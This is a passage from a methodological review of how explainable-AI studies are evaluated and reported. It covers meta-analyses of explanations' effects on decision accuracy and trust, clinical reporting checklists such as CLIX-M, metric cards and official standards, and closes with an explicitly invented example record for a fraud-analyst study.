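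The two meta-analyses also differ in what they count as an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues included confidence ratings, which tell people how sure the AI is but not why. Two of their 11 comparisons with AI alone tested such ratings and together carried about 20% of the weight. Haag instead allowed the AI-only group to see a confidence score. The similar effects of 0.07 and 0.09 therefore measure slightly different things.

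Standardizing can also change which result looks bigger. In Schemmer and colleagues' data, explanations raised accuracy from 68% to 74% in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, a standardized effect of 0.50. In an experiment on choosing insulin doses, rule-based explanations raised accuracy from 65% to 70%, an effect of 0.59. The insulin experiment had a larger effect despite the smaller gain because its participants' accuracy varied less.

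### What the narrowing left out

Haag's search found 235 articles that measured how people performed with a relevant type of explanation. Most of them dropped out at the next stage:

| Reason for exclusion | Articles |
|---|---|
| No control group | 82 |
| Same people tested under several conditions | 47 |
| No objective measure of right and wrong decisions | 37 |
| No explanation during the task itself | 19 |
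| Participants predicted the model's output instead of deciding | 15 |
| No standard deviation available | 8 |
| Included in the meta-analysis | 27 |

The largest group of articles could have contributed only if the researchers had designed their experiments differently. Another eight articles lacked only a standard deviation. Haag wrote to their authors but got no reply. In an earlier meta-analysis, Schemmer and colleagues had the same problem and read many values off charts. Two researchers did this separately, then discussed their differences. Haag reused some of their figures, so a misread chart could affect both meta-analyses.

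Excluding experiments that test the same people under several conditions prevents practice effects from distorting the average, but it also removes many studies of experts. Both experiments with fraud analysts would be excluded because the same three people worked under every condition. The experiment with neurosurgeons would be excluded too. Schemmer and colleagues note that their sample consisted entirely of online studies. The pooled results may therefore be a poor guide to how explanations affect experts at work.

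### A pooled correlation with trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled results for a different outcome, trust. They kept 90 studies from 1,305 search results and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218, I² = 78%). At that average, explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Their figures imply that the true correlation in a new study could be from about 0.01 to 0.37.

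The figures need some caution. Elsewhere in the paper, Atf and Lewis give the correlation as 0.194, with an interval of 0.174 to 0.210. They say they excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, yet they also say that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. It is unclear how those 30 yielded correlations. A correlation also doesn't show that explanations cause trust, since people who already trust a system may be more likely to call it explainable.

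A standard formula converts a correlation of 0.196 into a standardized difference of about 0.40, more than four times Haag's 0.09. Averaging the two would repeat the mistake in the worked example. Even comparing them is risky, because Haag's figure comes only from experiments with control groups.

### What counting positive results hides

Reviewers who don't pool results often count how many studies had positive ones instead. Raees and Papangelis found that measures meant to help people rely on AI appropriately had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. These counts don't show how large the effects were or how much weight each study should get.

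Reviews can also group unlike results. Among the studies that Ud Din and colleagues count as improving diagnosis, one reported that accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with example-based explanations. Another, the neurosurgeon experiment, found a larger rise, but mostly because of the AI's prediction.

Counting statistically significant results can also hide a real effect. Suppose explanations have a true effect of 0.25, and ten teams each test them with two groups of 50 people. Each team has only about a 24% chance of a significant result, so typically two or three of the ten would get one. A reader who counted those results might decide that explanations don't work, but pooling the ten studies would give an interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.37, which is clearly above zero.

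In the first meta-analysis, counting positive and negative results would give a near tie for the 11 comparisons with AI alone. Six effects were above zero and five were below, with one clearly positive and one clearly negative. The pooled interval also indicates that an average effect much above 0.30 is unlikely, which a count could not show.

The loss is greatest in medicine because the studies are so small. An experiment with five clinicians in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is very large, about two standard deviations or more. The 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed involved 861 clinicians in total. If all of them had taken part in closely matched experiments, split evenly between two groups, the pooled data could have detected an effect of about 0.19 standard deviations.

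Some questions need many comparable studies, such as whether explanations help more when the AI is less accurate or when users know more about AI. Haag could not test either, because most papers didn't report the relevant figures or the studies were too alike to compare.

### Summaries without pooling

A review can still organise studies so that readers see where evidence is missing. Pesapane and colleagues sorted their 14 mammography studies by the strongest test that each applied to its explanations:

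| Strongest test | Studies |
|---|---|
| Explanations looked plausible | 5 |
| Researchers measured their quality on the study's own data | 7 |
| Researchers checked them on data from elsewhere | 2 |
| Researchers tested their effect on radiologists or workflow | 0 |

None of these studies shows whether explanations help radiologists read mammograms, and this is clear without averaging their results. The ranking reflects how researchers tested the explanations, not how well the explanations worked, so a study in the third row may have found that its heatmaps were poor.

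Reviewers can also group studies that share a task and a type of reader. Ud Din and colleagues do this for three studies of prostate scans with radiologists. In two related studies with ten radiologists each, feature attributions got poor ratings and did not improve lesion detection. In the third, seven radiologists used interactive explanations based on clinical concepts, and the results were positive for understanding, trust and scoring accuracy. The samples are small and the designs differ, so these results justify testing the two types of explanation against each other but do not prove that concepts work better. If such a summary also lists each study's raw difference and its interval, a later analyst can pool any studies that match.

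## Reporting forms and official standards

Haag's meta-analysis excluded eight articles only because they did not report a standard deviation. A reporting form, which lists what every study should state, could prevent such exclusions with little effort. Getting teams to use the same metric would require a standard, but the official documents published so far mostly offer definitions and guidance.

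### CLIX-M, a checklist for clinical tools

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, present 14 items for studies of explanations in software that advises clinicians. They drew on a qualitative study from the Australian e-Health Research Centre, about the ethical risks of such software, and on recent papers found through PubMed. Eight of the items call for numbers, at least in some cases:

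| Item | What researchers report | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Why they provide explanations | None |
| 2. Domain relevance | Whether the explanation is relevant to the clinical task | Four-point scale, "very irrelevant" to "very relevant" |
| 3. Reasonableness | Whether it agrees with clinicians' reasoning | Four-point scale, "very incoherent" to "very coherent" |
| 4. Actionability | Whether a clinician can act on it | Four-point scale, "not actionable" to "highly actionable" |
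| 5. Correctness | How often it matches a known answer | Share correct, or hit rate and overlap for images |
| 6. Confidence | How certain the explanation is | Confidence intervals from resampled data or retrained models |
| 7. Consistency | Whether it changes with design choices | Agreement on features, their order and their sign |
| 8. Robustness | How they combined several explanation methods, if they did | None |
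| 9. Causal validity | Whether it captures causes | Error or rank correlation against known causes, if available |
| 10. Narrative reasoning | How explanations relate to the patient's course over time | None required |
| 11. Bias and fairness | How they used explanations to look for bias | Fairness metrics optional |
| 12. Troubleshooting | Which features drive right and wrong predictions | Frequencies, averages and standard deviations |
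| 13. Interpretation | What the findings mean beside earlier research | None |
| 14. Limitations | What the explanations can't do | None |

The three rating scales measure different things. A long hospital stay, for example, may be a relevant sign that a patient will get worse, but it gives the doctor nothing to act on. Brankovic and colleagues therefore advise against adding the ratings into one score, except as a rough impression of usability. They recommend using several experts and leave the pass mark to be set for each application.

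The checklist has gaps that matter for comparing studies. It defines "correctness" as agreement with a known answer, and the measures it suggests for images (hit rate and overlap) test plausibility. No item directly covers fidelity, so a team could complete all 14 without checking whether its explanations reflect the model. No item mentions SHAP's reference value either, although a team that tested its design choices under item 7 might report it.

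Some of the checklist's wording is also unclear. Item 3 is called "reasonableness" in the table and "coherence" in the accompanying text. The table's instructions for item 2, domain relevance, are to assess actionability, which is the subject of item 4. Two teams could both follow the instructions and still fill in these items differently.

Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional. They plan a Delphi process, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions until they approach agreement, and expect trials at several institutions to follow. They invite researchers to use the checklist in the meantime, although Barki, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, write that the developers want it validated before anyone adopts it as a reporting standard. The EQUATOR Network lists the checklist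 in its online library of reporting guidelines as *Clinician-informed explainable artificial intelligence evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025). The listing makes it easier to find but is not evidence that it works.

### What a self-declared match proves

Rotbei, Soler and colleagues (2026) state that their study, *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, follows CLIX-M. They used emergency department records from 11 Spanish hospitals to predict whether a patient with diabetes had dangerously low or dangerously high blood sugar. Their best models were 74% accurate with 20 features and 70% accurate with five.

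Those figures are less impressive than they look. In the first analysis, 897 of the 1,215 patients had low blood sugar, so a program that always answered "low" would also have been right 74% of the time, and in the second it would have been right 70% of the time. One of the eight models always answered "low", so it found every case of low blood sugar and no cases of high. The paper's separate detection rates imply that the better models beat this baseline by a few percentage points, so its figures are slightly inconsistent. The team acknowledges that it did not test simple baselines.

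Rotbei and colleagues' reporting matches CLIX-M only loosely. They refer to a "CLIX-M principle of simulatability", but none of the checklist's 14 items has that name. They report that practising clinicians reviewed the model's decision paths, but don't say how many took part or give ratings on the checklist's scales. They also say that several explanation methods agreed on the important features, but they give no agreement score and applied the methods to different models. The declaration shows that the team knew the checklist, but it isn't evidence that the explanations are good.

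An item-by-item account is more useful. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves published facts about six rare neuromuscular diseases and has a language model write a comparison with citations. The paper lists where it addresses each CLIX-M item, and counts 12 as fully addressed and two, causal validity and fairness, as partly addressed.

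The list is specific enough for readers to check, and some entries don't fit. Item 7 is about whether the same input gets the same explanation. Ahmed and colleagues cite a setting that makes the language model's output less random, but the numbers they give measure agreement between raters, which was 0.89 among language models acting as judges and 0.62 between senior clinicians. This agreement doesn't show that the explanations were consistent, because raters could agree about explanations that changed on every run.

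Under correctness, they report that the cited source directly supported 53% of 200 sampled claims and contradicted only 1%. For the rest, the source was on topic but did not make the claim. These figures measure whether a text agrees with the medical literature. A team using heatmaps would report overlap with a tumour under the same item, and a reader could not compare the two results.

### The XAI Evaluation Card

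CLIX-M describes a study, while the card proposed by Gipiškis and Kurasova describes a metric. They reviewed 11 surveys and found that researchers often introduce metrics without saying which property they measure or when the results are valid. Their card has 12 fields in four parts, and they completed one for deletion:

| Part | Fields | Entries for deletion, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, property, level of evaluation | Deletion area under the curve; fidelity; computed |
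| Scope | Context, assumptions | Feature scores for single cases, in images and text; the fill value must be meaningful |
| Validation | Software, evidence, gaming risk, known failures | Code available; sensitive to the fill value; strange inputs can lower the model's confidence; correlated features mislead |
| Relationships | Related metrics, handling of conflicts, limitations | Prefer deletion to its counterpart, insertion, when the aim is to find features the model needs; don't use it alone |

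The field for gaming risk is the most original. For example, an explanation method could score well on a deletion test by choosing features whose removal makes the input look unnatural, even if those features contributed little to the original prediction.

The example also contains an apparent mistake. It presents a high area as a good score, although a lower area is better, so a reader who followed the card would choose the worse of two explanations.

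The template has no field for a metric's formula, its range of possible scores or whether higher scores are better. Readers need these facts first when two papers use the same name for different metrics. A link to the code could supply all three, but adding them to the template would take one line.

Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge that the card does not settle which properties explanations should have, or whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same thing as "fidelity" in another. A team may choose any metric, and may mark a field as not applicable if it gives a reason. The proposal includes no test of whether completed cards lead to better or more comparable studies.

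Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration have proposed a third form in *Evaluating Explainability*. It covers the explanation method as well as the results and puts four tests in a fixed order: consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness to clinicians. Only methods that pass the first three go on to the test with people, which saves clinicians' time. The team demonstrated the first three tests on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion, but set no pass marks.

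Testing plausibility before fidelity could hide a dangerous model. In the FDA team's example, a classifier recognises sick patients from the background of the image. A faithful heatmap would highlight the background, so it would fail the plausibility test before anyone measured its fidelity. Testing fidelity first would show that the heatmap accurately reflected a faulty model.

### Whether checklists improve reporting

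The best-known medical checklist is CONSORT, which is for reports of randomised trials. A Cochrane review by Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) compared trial reports in journals that endorsed it with those in journals that did not. One checklist item is how researchers kept staff from knowing which group the next patient would join. In endorsing journals, 45% of 876 trials described this adequately, compared with 22% of 1,520 trials in other journals.

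The difference is large, but endorsing journals may have been more careful anyway, and few of the evaluations in the review adjusted for such differences between journals. More than half of the trials in endorsing journals still left the information out.

A randomised experiment had less encouraging results. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) studied 1,689 manuscripts on animal research submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*. The journal chose some at random and required their authors to submit a completed copy of ARRIVE, a checklist for animal studies. No accepted paper in either group met every item, and the requirement clearly improved only one detail, the description of how the animals were kept.

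These results suggest that a reporting form helps little if nobody checks the answers. Forms also cover only what papers report, so two studies can each complete the same form perfectly and still be impossible to compare.

### What official documents require

None of the main official documents gives researchers a common test for explanations, at least in its published scope, summary or legal duties:

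| Document | Status | Main content | Metric, threshold or test procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) | Technical specification | Definitions, types of explanation and guidance on choosing a method | None in its scope |
| IEEE 2894 (2024) | Guide | Types of method, where they apply and how to evaluate them | None named in its summary |
| NIST's four principles (2021) | Voluntary | Qualities an explainable system should have | None |
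| EU AI Act (2024) | Law | Transparency of high-risk systems and explanations of some decisions | None for explanations |

Two international standards bodies published the first, ISO/IEC (2025), in September 2025 to help organisations comply with rules on explainability, whatever terms those rules use. It offers a "non-exhaustive taxonomy" of approaches, and one clause covers evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations.

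The definitions in a March 2025 ISO/IEC draft could reduce some confusion over terms. The draft uses "behavioural accuracy" for how well the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's decisions. Stefanowski calls a similar property fidelity, but a separate name would distinguish it from fidelity to the model's reasoning.

The same draft defines "explanation" broadly. An explanation can express a rationale, which identifies what affected the decision, or a justification, which only has to be a sufficient reason for it. If a bank's model rejected an applicant because of her postcode, a statement that her income was too low could still count as an explanation, provided that low income was enough to justify refusal. A study could therefore use the draft's definition correctly without showing that its explanations were faithful.

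IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes technical standards, approved its *Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in February 2024. The guide promises "measurable solutions" for evaluating accuracy, privacy and security, but it offers options rather than binding requirements. Another IEEE project, *P2976 XAI*, has the more ambitious stated aim of defining requirements that a system must meet to count as partly or fully explainable.

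The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists four principles for explainable AI. A system should give reasons for its outputs, make those reasons understandable to the intended audience, ensure they correctly reflect its process, and operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident. The third principle is essentially fidelity, but NIST doesn't prescribe a way to measure it.

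Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) cites an analysis which concluded that the Act's provisions are too abstract to yield specific metrics.

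Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, similarly criticise existing transparency standards and propose a scoresheet for specifying what a particular system must explain. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of systems that explain their own behaviour, found no unified standard for evaluating explanations. Researchers chose the metrics they judged suitable for each application. For now, readers can infer almost nothing about how a study scored its explanations from a claim that it "complies with" one of these documents.

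### Objections to standardising

One objection to official standards is that the field isn't ready for them. Dembinsky and colleagues list practical thresholds as an open question, and a pass mark set today could entrench a metric that later turns out to be poor. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) argues that standard metrics would make regulatory requirements clearer, but that is true only if the metrics measure what the rules are meant to protect. For example, a bank's advice to an applicant can be useful to her and still score badly on sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

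The objection is therefore a good argument against fixing thresholds now, but not against common reporting. Researchers can state the reference value they used without requiring others to use it, or to use one explanation method for every purpose. Later researchers need these details to find out which metrics should become standards.

Developers may also tune their methods to whatever metric a standard names. The card's field for gaming risk can make readers aware of this but can't prevent it. Teams can reduce the risk by reporting a second metric not used during development, along with the score of a random explanation. Registering the choice of metrics in advance would also help.

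Forms also take time to complete. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest adding their card to existing conference checklists. A language model could draft the factual entries from the paper, leaving the authors to judge matters such as gaming risk. This would help with the writing, but most of the work in CLIX-M is recruiting clinicians and retraining models. Brankovic and colleagues accept that the clinical items may not matter if the only aim is to find faults in a model. Requiring ARRIVE had only a weak effect, so a short form that reviewers check is probably more useful than a long one that goes unchecked.

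### A one-page record

The record below covers the facts a reader needs to compare two studies. The example is an invented test of whether SHAP helps fraud analysts at online shops.

| Entry | Invented fraud study |
|---|---|
| Question | Do analysts make more correct decisions with a risk score and an explanation than with the score alone? |
| Topic, reader and use | Why the model flagged one payment; professional fraud analysts; approve or decline |
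| Data | 300,000 card payments, January–June 2026; 1.5% fraud; duplicates removed; trained on January–April, tested on May–June; no resampling |
| Model and output | XGBoost with 40 features; probability of fraud |
| Explanation method | SHAP, marginal version; software version and code published; six highest-scoring features shown |
| Reference data | 1,000 honest payments drawn at random from the training data |
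| Variation | Ten different reference samples; on average, 90% of the top six features stayed the same |
| Computed metric | Fidelity: average fall in the probability of fraud when the median honest value replaces each of the six features; higher is better |
| Computed result | 0.31 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.33); 0.06 for six random features |
| Participants | 40 analysts from three companies, 20 assigned at random to each group |
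| Task | 100 test payments each, 20 of them fraudulent; the model was right on 80 |
| Comparison | The same payments and risk scores, without explanations |
| Main result | 81% correct with explanations, 79% without; standard deviation 6 points in each group; difference 2 points (95% interval −1.8 to 5.8) |
| When the model was right | 90% correct with explanations, 85% without |
| When the model was wrong | 45% correct with explanations, 55% without |
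| Plan and access | Metric, main outcome and number of analysts registered in advance; results for each analyst public; payment data private |
| Not tested | Money saved, or accuracy at the normal fraud rate |

A reader can learn more from this record than from the claim that SHAP "improved accuracy by 2 points". The interval includes zero, so the study doesn't establish an improvement. The two rows below the main result also suggest that explanations made analysts more willing to follow the model, whether it was right or wrong. A later meta-analysis could use the standard deviation to calculate an effect size of 2 / 6 = 0.33.

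Teams in other fields could keep the same entries. A team studying chest X-rays would describe the scanner and the hospitals that supplied the images, name the layer that Grad-CAM used, and say who marked the diseased areas. A team studying network intrusions would add the share of altered records that broke the network's rules. Researchers whose study had no participants would write "none" in the rows about people, so that readers would not mistake a fidelity score for evidence of better decisions.
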